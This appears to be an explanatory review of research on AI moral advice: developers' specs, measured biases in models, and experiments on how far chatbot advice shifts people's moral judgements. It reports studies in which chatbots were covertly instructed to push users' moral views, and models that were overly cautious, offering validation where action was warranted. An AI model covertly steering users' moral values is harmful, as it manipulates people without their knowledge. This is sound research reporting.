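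The revision gives more guidance on how a model can influence someone without deciding for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who is about to send an angry email they might later regret. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". Under this guidance, a model advising the gearbox seller could describe how the buyer would probably feel on finding the fault and ask whether the seller would be comfortable with that. It could not add the fault to the listing without telling him, even if it expected him to agree eventually.

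Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the choice is difficult. This is a serious weakness in rules for moral advice, since people often ask for it because the answer isn't obvious to them.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, but one it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. The company reasons that if it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

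Anthropic starts from the character it wants Claude to have. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of *Claude's constitution*, which describes the values the company wants Claude to hold, and they explain their reasons at length, hoping Claude will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the October revision widened the difference.

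The two approaches lead to much the same defaults in everyday advice. Askell and Carlsmith say an over-cautious model's faults include lecturing or moralising when nobody asked. They want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions that are theirs to make, and to give balanced information on questions where reasonable people disagree because their values differ. The approaches differ slightly in what the model may say about itself. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude can decline to share a view on a contested issue while acknowledging that it has one. In OpenAI's 2025 examples, a model may answer that it has no opinion on affirmative action.

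Neither set of defaults is morally neutral. A critic in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls Anthropic's constitution aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic) because it treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, a learntechmaury newsletter post, describes the same document as mostly avoiding a stand on specific values, apart from a few absolute prohibitions. Both readings can be right. A model may take no side on abortion and still assume, in every conversation about an ageing parent or an unhappy marriage, that the decision belongs to the user, though some people believe it belongs to the family.

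Both companies also admit that their models don't always behave as described. Anthropic warns that Claude might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. The rules describe the advice the developers want their models to give, so researchers have to collect actual answers to find out what advice people get.

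### Why a high rating doesn't make advice right

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The study also found that people preferred the moral justifications of GPT models to those of a representative sample of Americans.

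The comparison with Appiah is the more impressive of the two, because ordinary survey respondents have little reason to polish what they write. It shows that a model can produce moral advice that readers find at least as good as a respected professional's, but not that the advice is right. A reader who rates an answer as "correct" is reporting agreement with it, and there is no answer key for checking the reader or the columnist. If most readers share a moral mistake, an adviser who makes the same mistake will score well.

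Preference tuning makes this problem worse. Developers train models to produce answers that people prefer, and a rating study then asks people which answers they prefer. If the training worked, a model should score highly whether raters rewarded moral insight or a warm, well-organised tone. A newspaper columnist also has other aims, such as interesting readers who don't face the dilemma being discussed.

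Ratings of finished advice are also weak evidence of whether people would ask for it. Someone asked whether a computer should give moral guidance may show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice or decisions because a machine made them, and still admire a particular answer after reading it. If the quality of the text wins people over, a researcher who asks only before they see the advice will find more resistance than one who asks only afterwards.

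The most basic limitation is that a person who rates one answer to one question can't see how the model would have answered a slightly different question. Two answers can each be thoughtful and persuasive but recommend opposite things in the same situation, so researchers have to ask the question more than once to find the inconsistency.

### A bias towards doing nothing, and towards "no"

In the first study of *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some were collective action problems, in which a person can do what is best for themselves or contribute to the common good. In others, the action with the better overall outcome would break a moral rule, such as a rule against harming one person to help several.

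The models were more altruistic than the human respondents in the collective action problems. This is not clearly a fault. A model gives up nothing when it recommends a sacrifice, but people often ask for moral advice because their own interest is distorting their view. An adviser that leans slightly towards altruism might be useful to them, though they might also find it easy to ignore.

In the dilemmas about rules and outcomes, the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Some of this could reflect a defensible moral view, since many philosophers hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The second study, with 474 participants, also found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so their advice could reverse when the wording was reversed. No moral theory supports this second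 bias, and the human participants did not show it.

A woman discovers that a colleague has been padding his expenses, and she can report him or keep quiet. A "no" tells her to keep quiet if she asks "Should I report him?", but to report him if she asks "Should I keep quiet?" Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would favour reporting 40% of the time and silence 60% of the time if wording had no effect, and that its bias towards "no" lowers the rate of "yes" answers to each question by 20 percentage points.

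| Her question | "Yes" | "No" | What she will usually hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I report him? | 40 − 20 = 20% | 80% | Keep quiet |
| Should I keep quiet? | 60 − 20 = 40% | 60% | Report him |

Keeping quiet is usually right if she asks the first question and usually wrong if she asks the second, even though the colleague, the money and the company are the same.

The two answers together show the size of the bias. If wording made no difference, the two "yes" rates would add up to 100%, because she has only two options. Here they add up to 60%. Dividing the missing 40 points evenly between the two questions gives a bias of 20 points. Support for reporting is 20% under one wording and 60% under the other, so without the bias it would be the average, 40%.

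The remaining mild preference for silence could reflect either a judgement about the case or omission bias. Distinguishing the two requires another version of the story, in which the company's software will send the claim to the auditors unless she stops it. If the preference reflects a judgement that the colleague deserves a second chance, the model should now advise her to stop it, whereas a model with omission bias will tend to advise her to leave the software alone, even though the colleague will then be reported.

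Cheung and colleagues found the same two biases in a third study, which had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts, so the biases aren't confined to philosophers' thought experiments. The models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of these biases by comparing versions of Llama with and without tuning for conversation. Meta, Llama's developer, releases both the tuned version and the one that has only learned to predict text. The two share the same training text, so a bias that appears only after tuning is unlikely to come from that text. The researchers concluded that the biases probably arise when developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot, but they could not say which part of the tuning was responsible. One possibility is that raters penalise a model more heavily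 for recommending something drastic than for recommending waiting, even when waiting has its own drawbacks.

These biases could turn an honest adviser into a weak facilitator of unethical behaviour. "Should I tell the buyer about the gearbox?" is a question about whether to act, so both biases favour silence. A good model would probably still say yes, because the case for disclosure is clear. In a closer case, though, someone who would rather not act can get the answer they want by asking the question naturally, without trying to manipulate the model.

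### Recognising harm without recommending action

Most people describe a situation rather than demand a yes or no. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested roughly this kind of request. Van Nuenen gave four models the text of 11,565 posts from a Reddit community for relationship advice, written between October 2025 and January 2026, with no further instructions. He then compared each model's reply with the highest-voted substantial comment from another user.

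In one post, a man who had saved for eight years while living with his parents resented that he would have to pay for most of a house because his girlfriend earned less. He wondered whether to break up with her. The top comment said he should, because she deserved someone better and he sounded selfish. A model's reply thanked him for sharing his feelings, organised his worries under headings such as "Open Communication", and offered help with planning a conversation.

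This contrast held across the whole collection. Human comments contained about five times as much language recommending or permitting action as language that only validated feelings, while the models' replies contained about a quarter as much. Van Nuenen found that models used terms such as "gaslighting" or "red flags" about as often as people did, so they seemed to recognise many of the same problems, but they were much less likely to tell anyone to leave.

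The models had only one person's account, so uncertainty about what was going on could justify their caution. To test this, van Nuenen selected 153 posts on which at least 70% of the substantial comments used language about leaving. Many involved abuse, threats to someone's safety or discovered infidelity. A cautious but well-calibrated adviser should be more direct in such cases. The models still recommended leaving at only about half the human rate, and the gap widened as he raised the 70% threshold.

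Part of that gap comes from how he chose the posts. Selecting threads in which people said "leave" guarantees a high human rate, and a stricter threshold raises it further, whatever the models do. A fairer test would identify dangerous situations without using the commenters' advice, for example by having domestic violence counsellors read the posts. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the contrast between action and validation also appears in the full set of posts.

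The measurements are crude but probably good enough. Van Nuenen counted words and phrases from prepared lists instead of asking another model to judge the replies. Two people then compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they agreed on which reply favoured it more.

This does not show that the Reddit users gave better advice. Votes on the site favour answers that sound certain, and van Nuenen notes that the community assumes people can afford to leave and have somewhere to go. He uses its advice as a baseline for comparison, not as the correct answer. Leaving an abusive partner can also be dangerous, so advice to plan carefully may be better than a one-word instruction to leave. Still, a model that suggests open communication to someone who has described threats is making a recommendation,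 possibly a harmful one, even if its tone is neutral.

The models' restraint resembles OpenAI's instruction that a model not decide whether someone's relationship is over. That rule can't explain the whole pattern, because only one of the four models, GPT-4.1-nano, came from OpenAI. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral's Ministral 8B. Van Nuenen lists safety tuning, the averaging of many outlooks in the training text, and the general design of assistants as plausible causes. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions gives some support to safety tuning as a cause, though they studied a different kind of answer.

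The models disagreed even before they gave any advice. When van Nuenen had them sort the posts into 70 categories, all four chose the same category for only 17.8% of posts. One post came from a 19-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that she spend every weekend with his family. GPT-4.1-nano classified this as a boundary violation, while the other three chose labels such as family conflict or unequal effort, which imply no wrongdoing. Even careful people would rarely all agree with so many overlapping categories, but the label matters because it determines whether there is a wrong to advise about. Even when the models agreed that a post described harm, they still differed in how often they recommended leaving.

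Models can be too decisive when the format forces a choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues asked several prominent models which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The models weighed the patients' characteristics very differently than people did. People sometimes expressed indecision, but the models rarely did, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Further training on a small number of examples often made the models more consistent and more willing to be undecided. Models' hesitation over relationship questions and confidence about who should receive a kidney suggest that how firmly a model advises depends heavily on the form of the request, and may be a poor guide to how difficult the moral question is.

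### Contradictions within a single moral theory

A model that gives two answers could be defended as drawing on two respectable theories, since moral philosophy is itself divided. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, tried to rule this out by testing each theory separately: deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges them by their effects on overall wellbeing; and virtue ethics, which judges them by what a person of good character would do.

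For each theory, the researchers wrote scenarios about conflicts such as truth against consequences or fairness against efficiency. They put three differently framed questions about each scenario to a model and translated its answers into deontic logic, a notation for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Writing *d* for telling the buyer about the gearbox, two answers might become:

O(*d*): disclosure is obligatory

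P(¬*d*): it is permissible not to disclose

These contradict each other, because an act is obligatory exactly when not doing it is impermissible. The researchers compared the three answers in pairs and counted how many pairs contained a contradiction. The rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

The highest figure may rest on very few comparisons. Each scenario has three pairs, so seven contradictory pairs out of nine would produce it. The translation can also create contradictions that were not in the answers. "You must disclose the fault if the buyer can't discover it" is compatible with "you needn't mention it if the buyer's mechanic has already found it", but the two contradict each other if the translation drops the conditions. Nokhiz and colleagues used AI agents based on Google's Gemini together with human annotators to translate the answers. They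 also varied the framing to bring out slightly different moral tensions, so some changes of answer may have been reasonable.

Even a much lower rate would matter to someone seeking advice. Nokhiz and colleagues note that all three theories require consistency in some form: rules that apply to everyone alike, stable preferences between outcomes, or integrity of character. A seller who rephrases his question and is told he has a different duty has no reason to trust one answer over the other, unless the model can explain what changed.

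That study used small models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Van Nuenen also chose inexpensive models, because running thousands of posts through the most capable ones would have cost too much, and Cheung and colleagues' models date from 2024. None of the three studies tested a leading model from 2026, so the size of these faults in current products is uncertain. More capable models may well contradict themselves less. The bias towards inaction is harder to predict because it seems to come from tuning, which developers redo with each new model. They could correct or strengthen the bias without meaning to.

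## How far AI advice moves people's moral judgements

People usually say they trust a human moral adviser more than an AI one, but when they read advice and then judge a case, AI advice often shifts their judgement about as much as human advice does. Both findings concern what people think is right, such as whether a seller ought to mention a faulty gearbox. Experiments on donations and honesty address whether people would act on that judgement even if it meant losing money.

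### Less trust, similar influence

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four experiments with 2,604 people on attitudes to artificial moral advisers, AI systems designed or used to give ethical guidance. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read advice about whether to sacrifice one person for the sake of several others. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones, and were warier of utilitarian advice whoever gave it. Even people who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human. Participants also expected AI to be utilitarian, so they may distrust it partly because of the moral outlook they imagine it has, whatever it has just advised.

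*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens, Bocian and colleagues, 2026) examined both trust and influence among 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, but they still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice. Deontological advice was both more trusted and more influential than utilitarian advice.

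In the first study of *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), 189 people in the UK read six everyday dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants read four sentences of advice, either altruistic (keep the promise) or egoistic (take the $300), and rated what should be done on a 100-point scale. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a human with a doctorate in philosophy.

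Participants who read egoistic advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more egoistic than those who read altruistic advice. Whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or an AI made no detectable difference to their answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100). They also rated altruistic advice far better than egoistic advice (78.9 against 39.2). Because nobody gave an answer before reading the advice, the study can't show whether the egoistic advice made answers more egoistic, the altruistic advice made them more altruistic, or both.

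Wolff's doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?* (University of Regensburg, 2026), also compared altruistic with egoistic advice. One of its four studies used twenty everyday dilemmas and varied whether they involved people who were socially close or distant. Both kinds of advice shifted decisions, and AI advice was as persuasive as human advice. Closeness affected how persuasive the advice was, but did not make either adviser more persuasive than the other. In another study, participants decided first, then received advice and decided again. They were much less likely to stick with their first decision if the advice opposed it.

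In Wolff's most direct comparison, participants received advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two disagreed, participants chose between them based on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for either adviser. Like most of these experiments, this one failed to find a difference, which is weaker evidence than showing that the two advisers are equally influential. The result is more convincing because several teams, using different dilemmas, have also failed to find a difference.

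Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict if they felt positively about AI in general, and that whether the verdict agreed with their existing beliefs also mattered.

The gap may arise because questions about trust and changes of judgement measure different things. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between how trustworthy people think an AI is, whether they trust it, and whether they behave as if they did. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who followed a robot adviser's advice gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. People who do this can follow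 a machine's advice and still sincerely report that they don't trust it.

### Separating the verdict from the reasons

The military participants' explanations could be accurate, and the advice may have reminded them of a good reason that changed their minds. Or they may have adopted the recommendation first and found a reason for it afterwards. Adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, rather than because of the reasons given, is called deference. Philosophers care about the difference partly because someone who defers may reach the right answer without understanding why it is right.

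Asking people whether they were convinced by the AI's reasons or deferred to its verdict is unreliable, but an experiment can separate the two by keeping the verdict fixed and varying the reasons. Some participants read "You should tell the buyer, because he can't discover the fault and will have to pay for the repair." Others read only "You should tell the buyer." The first version should move people further if the reasons convince them, while both versions should move them equally if they defer to the verdict.

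Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, ran this test on the bridge version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. The researchers had already used this dilemma in a 2023 study. ChatGPT, then newly released, sometimes recommended sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it. Of the participants who read its advice in favour, 63% thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against. When the researchers attributed the same text to a human moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. All that advice included an argument, so the 2023 study could not show whether the argument made a difference.

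In the new experiment, half the participants received the recommendation without the argument. The researchers analysed responses from 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

| Adviser and advice | Thought pushing was right when advised to push | Thought pushing was right when advised not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
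| Moral adviser, no argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The gap in the last column shows how far the advice moved people. Arguments did not widen it for either adviser. The gap was smaller when ChatGPT gave an argument than when it didn't, though that difference could be due to chance. Every group received advice, so the table doesn't show how people would have judged without it. Since most people in other research think it wrong to push the stranger, the advice to push probably moved people more than the advice not to.

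Krügel and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas are unpleasant and that people welcome any advice that gets them out of one, though in the published version, *Justification optional* (2026), they say only that advice "might" offer a way out. They also argue that people who follow a chatbot's advice justify this to themselves afterwards by judging the advice plausible, because they can't credit the adviser. Participants who followed the advice rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the human adviser's, but they rated its advice as more plausible, even though the wording was identical. When the advice came with an argument, the plausibility ratings were 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the human adviser, on a scale from 0 to 6.

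This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from comparing only people who followed the advice. Suppose people follow a human adviser whether or not the advice seems plausible, but follow ChatGPT only when its advice seems plausible. Those who followed ChatGPT would then give higher plausibility ratings even if they weren't trying to justify their choice. Among all participants, including those who rejected the advice, the difference in plausibility ratings was only about 0.2 points, which suggests that at least some of the difference among followers comes from who chose to follow.

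### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

If people defer to an adviser because they think it is good, one with a poor record should be less persuasive. Landes and colleagues tested this in their second study, in which 490 people believed they were helping to evaluate an experimental chatbot called AdviceAI. Participants first judged a dilemma, either the laptop sale or one about a used car, and then asked AdviceAI questions of their own. It gave half of them useful answers, but the researchers had told it to give the rest advice that only looked useful. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant.

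After this, everyone saw normal advice about the original dilemma and judged the dilemma again. Just before this final advice, participants rated AdviceAI's quality at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 if its earlier answers had been bad, compared with 38 if they had been useful. Yet the bad answers had almost no effect on persuasion. According to the published estimates, egoistic advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether the earlier answers had been sensible or ridiculous. Altruistic advice moved people in the other direction by 6 points after useful answers and 11 after useless ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

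Egoistic advice moved participants' judgements more than altruistic advice did, even though participants thought less of an adviser that gave it. One likely reason is that they started much closer to the altruistic end of the scale, which left more room to move towards the selfish end.

The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI and received egoistic advice. One group saw the ordinary arguments for selling the laptop to the higher bidder. Another saw a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the situation, which kept the text about as long. Keeping the length similar improves on the trolley experiment, where removing the argument also made the advice shorter. A third group read that laptops might become sentient and feel unappreciated if sold for only $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the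 higher price.

Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than no reasons. The two groups together moved from 25.3 to 16.9 on the scale from −50 (egoistic) to 50 (altruistic). People who read the absurd reasons moved about 7 points away from the recommendation. The researchers had not predicted this reversal when they registered the study, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The finding that absurd reasons remove the advice's persuasive effect is more secure.

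Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if the advice "seems good enough". They check the answer for obvious nonsense and, if they find none, shift their judgement towards it without weighing the arguments. People would then be judging the current answer and not the adviser's record, which would explain why nonsense about the laptop mattered but AdviceAI's earlier nonsense didn't.

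The conclusion that good reasons add nothing is uncertain. By a rough calculation from the published figures, which assumes groups of equal size, the advice shifted judgements by about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a true difference of up to about 7 points, in which case good reasons would double the effect of a bare recommendation. The trolley results make a difference that large less likely, because arguments had no effect there.

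A more basic problem is that participants in both experiments could supply the missing reasons themselves. They already knew from the trolley problem that five people would die, and from the laptop dilemma that they could make an extra $100. Someone who reads "sell it for more money" may think about what they could do with $100 and be convinced by that, rather than defer to the advice. A better test would use a reason that people are likely to miss. The man with the faulty gearbox may not have realised that a short test drive won't reveal the problem. If advice that pointed this out moved him no further than a bare "tell the buyer", the case for deference would be much stronger.

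Participants' own accounts don't establish how far the advice moved them. In the laptop study, people who saw good reasons said the advice was better justified and made them rethink more, but their answers did not move detectably further. Most participants said the AI had not affected their answer, and rejected the idea that its recommendation was itself a reason to change. Some of them were presumably unaffected, since the average shift was modest.

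Reasons may have more effect on whom people ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers discussing eight everyday dilemmas. The first adviser recommended the option that a participant's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. The second appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant's values in both its recommendation and its reasons. Participants said they would consult the second adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. Random choice would have given each adviser a third, so the preference was modest.

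That preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted none of them also rose, from 12% if the adviser would only be consulted to 38% if it would act for them. Park and colleagues measured preferences, not persuasion, so their result is compatible with the findings on deference. People may choose an adviser for its reasoning and then move towards its recommendations without examining that reasoning closely.

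### Measuring a change in moral outlook

All these experiments measured judgements within minutes of the advice, so the shifts may not have lasted. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with a model could change people's general moral leanings, and whether any change lasted.

They needed a way to measure those leanings. Counting how often people refuse to harm one person to save several isn't enough, because a refusal may reflect a strong commitment to a rule against harm or only a weak concern for the larger number. Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates these motives by comparing responses to two sets of dilemmas. In incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act has the better overall outcome, so concern for outcomes favours the act and a rule against harm forbids it. In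 congruent dilemmas, a similar act brings too little benefit to justify the harm, so both considerations favour rejecting it.

The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability *U*, the utilitarian score. When it doesn't, a rule against harm decides the answer with probability *D*, the deontological score. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The two scores follow from how often the person rejects harm in each set:

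*U* = *P*(reject | congruent) − *P*(reject | incongruent)

*D* = *P*(reject | incongruent) / (1 − *U*)

Suppose a woman rejects the harmful act in nine of ten congruent dilemmas and six of ten incongruent ones. Her *U* is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and her *D* is 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. A man who rejects six of ten in both sets refuses as often as she does when rules and outcomes conflict, but his *U* is zero and his *D* is 0.6. Better outcomes sometimes change her answers but not his. *D* can't be calculated for anyone who rejects every congruent act and no incongruent one, because *U* is then 1 and the formula for *D* divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude a few such people.

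Their first study had three stages. Participants judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each one with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had programmed to reason either from rules or from outcomes, then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without the model. The discussions averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Of the 160 people who started, 124 remained in the final analysis, 60 with the rule-based model and 64 with the outcome-based one.

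The table shows the differences between the two groups as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between their means measured in standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Difference between the groups | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological score (higher with the rule-based model) | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score (higher with the outcome-based model) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

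Each model raised the score for its own theory and barely changed the score for the other. Two weeks later, the difference in deontological scores had shrunk by about 40% and the difference in utilitarian scores by about 25%. The researchers call this "only slight decay", which understates the decline, but a medium or larger effect after two weeks is still impressive for a single session.

They also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer than deontological ones, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant. With about 60 people in each group, this isn't good evidence of a difference. Both average scores fell after the session, the utilitarian score by 0.16 standardised points and the deontological score by 0.23.

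The larger uncertainty is whether participants' principles changed or only their answers to these dilemmas. Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting change as internalisation, meaning that participants had adopted the model's principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may simply have remembered their earlier answers. Testing people on 20 new dilemmas would distinguish between these explanations. The study also did not vary the models' reasons while holding their verdicts fixed, so even a lasting change could have begun as deference to the models.

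### From dilemmas to public policy

The second study did, to some extent, test people on new questions. Lyu and colleagues assigned 274 Americans to discuss the dilemmas with one of the two models or to judge them alone. All of them then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not discussed, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists.

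Compared with people who worked alone, those who used the rule-based model had higher deontological scores (*d* = 0.77) and lower utilitarian ones (−0.75). The outcome-based model raised utilitarian scores (0.67) and had no clear effect on deontological ones. The researchers estimated that the rule-based model, by raising deontological scores, reduced agreement with ten of the 11 policies by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. It also reduced willingness to vote for each of the 11. The outcome-based model had no such effect on any policy.

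The affected policies came from both sides of politics. The researchers' explanation is that each policy was new, so supporting it meant approving an action that might violate a moral value, while rejecting it kept things as they were. Someone the model had made more cautious about causing harm might therefore reject both the death penalty and a gun ban.

These are estimates of an indirect effect, the part of the model's influence that runs through the deontological score. Random assignment alone can't establish that effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to a model but not to a level of deontological commitment. Someone who tends to say no to proposals would score as more deontological, because the score rises with each rejected act, and would also reject more policies. The two would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. An indirect effect can also be offset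 by the model's other effects on policy views, for instance through the lower utilitarian scores, leaving little overall change. Several of the estimates also only just exclude zero, which is weaker evidence when a study tests 11 policies on two measures each.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used much shorter conversations and had the chatbot try to push ratings of immorality both up and down. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people, with an average age of about 23, rated how immoral eight acts were on a nine-point scale. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly and a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. They discussed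 the act in four of these conversations and a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, in the other four.

In the moral conversations, the chatbot was instructed to push against the participant's first rating without ever revealing which way it was pushing. If the participant rated an act above five, the chatbot tried to lower the rating by bringing up, for example, situational pressure or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below five, it tried to raise it by stressing foreseeable harm or the duties that came with a role.

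When the chatbot argued for leniency, average ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and were 6.81 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and were later 4.67. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations. The leniency figures come from the 47 people who completed the follow-up, but the strictness figures come from only 26, because many participants never gave a rating low enough for the chatbot to raise. The researchers report very large standardised effects, some above two standard deviations after two weeks. The raw changes are easier to interpret and less dramatic, ranging from half a point to a point and a half out of nine.

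Regression to the mean could produce a similar result in this design. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by less extreme ones, even if nothing happens in between, and the chatbot always pushed ratings in the direction they would tend to move anyway. Teng and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at high and low ratings of the acts that participants had not discussed. These ratings did not move noticeably during the session, so regression to the mean does not appear to explain the immediate effect.

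The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the following two weeks, high ratings of the undiscussed acts fell significantly, while ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion persisted. It also means ratings of the discussed and undiscussed acts became more alike after the session, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the effect grew stronger. For strictness, the same comparison was inconclusive.

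Talking about cats and dogs is also a limited comparison. It controls for the passage of time and for chatting to an AI, but not for spending five minutes thinking about a moral question. People with strong first reactions might moderate them after discussing the act with anyone, even a chatbot that wasn't trying to influence them. Adding conversations about the same acts with a chatbot instructed to remain balanced would show how much of the change was due to persuasion.

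The change in moral judgement also did not consistently extend to punishment. Participants who came to see an act as less immoral did not clearly want less punishment for it. Those whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted significantly more punishment two weeks later, but not straight after the conversation. This delay is odd and may be noise in a small sample.

### Obliging participants and models told to persuade

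Both studies of lasting change could have been influenced by demand effects, in which participants guess what the researchers expect and respond accordingly. This can happen in any study that asks the same question before and after a conversation, because participants may guess that their answers are supposed to change. Someone who had discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that appealed to rules every time could easily notice the pattern. The follow-up without the model reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it, since participants were still answering the same researchers' questions.

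Participants in the Hong Kong study would have found it harder to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the chatbot could argue for leniency about one act and strictness about the next. Teng and colleagues also say that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. The ratings don't show this, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. A more direct test would have been to ask participants afterwards what they thought the chatbot had been trying to do.

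The cases about squirrels and sentient laptops are some evidence against a simple demand effect. If participants just wanted to please the researchers by following the AI, they should have followed it in these cases too, but they did the opposite. However, they thought they were helping to assess the quality of AdviceAI's answers, so rejecting a ridiculous one may have seemed helpful.

Both studies of lasting change also used models with instructions that ordinary assistants don't have. One team instructed GPT-4o to argue from a single moral theory, and the other told its chatbot to shift people's ratings without revealing that aim. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic ask their models to give balanced information on contested moral questions. The experiments therefore show what a business could do by adding a few paragraphs of background instructions to a model, which is worrying. They don't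 measure what happens when someone asks a standard chatbot about a family argument.

Everyday use could have a smaller effect, because an ordinary assistant's advice is less forceful in any one conversation, or a larger one, because people may consult it hundreds of times. If the advice changes with the wording of the question, as researchers have found, many of these small effects would cancel out. The effects of a consistent bias, such as the bias towards inaction that Cheung and colleagues found, would not cancel out in this way. Nobody has yet tracked whether people who rely on such models for months come to favour inaction more.

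## How people respond to moral and immoral instructions from an AI supervisor

Unlike a chatbot that advises a stranger, an AI supervisor can have power over people, because it may appraise their work and help decide their pay. Suppose the man with the faulty gearbox works for a car dealership, where software assigns his sales and scores his performance. If the software tells him to mention the fault, he may do so because he agrees or because he wants a good score. If it tells him to keep quiet, he still wants a good score, but obeying would go against his conscience.

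Advice from an ordinary chatbot shifts people's moral judgements about as much as human advice does. But in the experiments so far, people obey a human supervisor more than an AI one, whether they are told to help someone or harm them.

### Six requests for generosity

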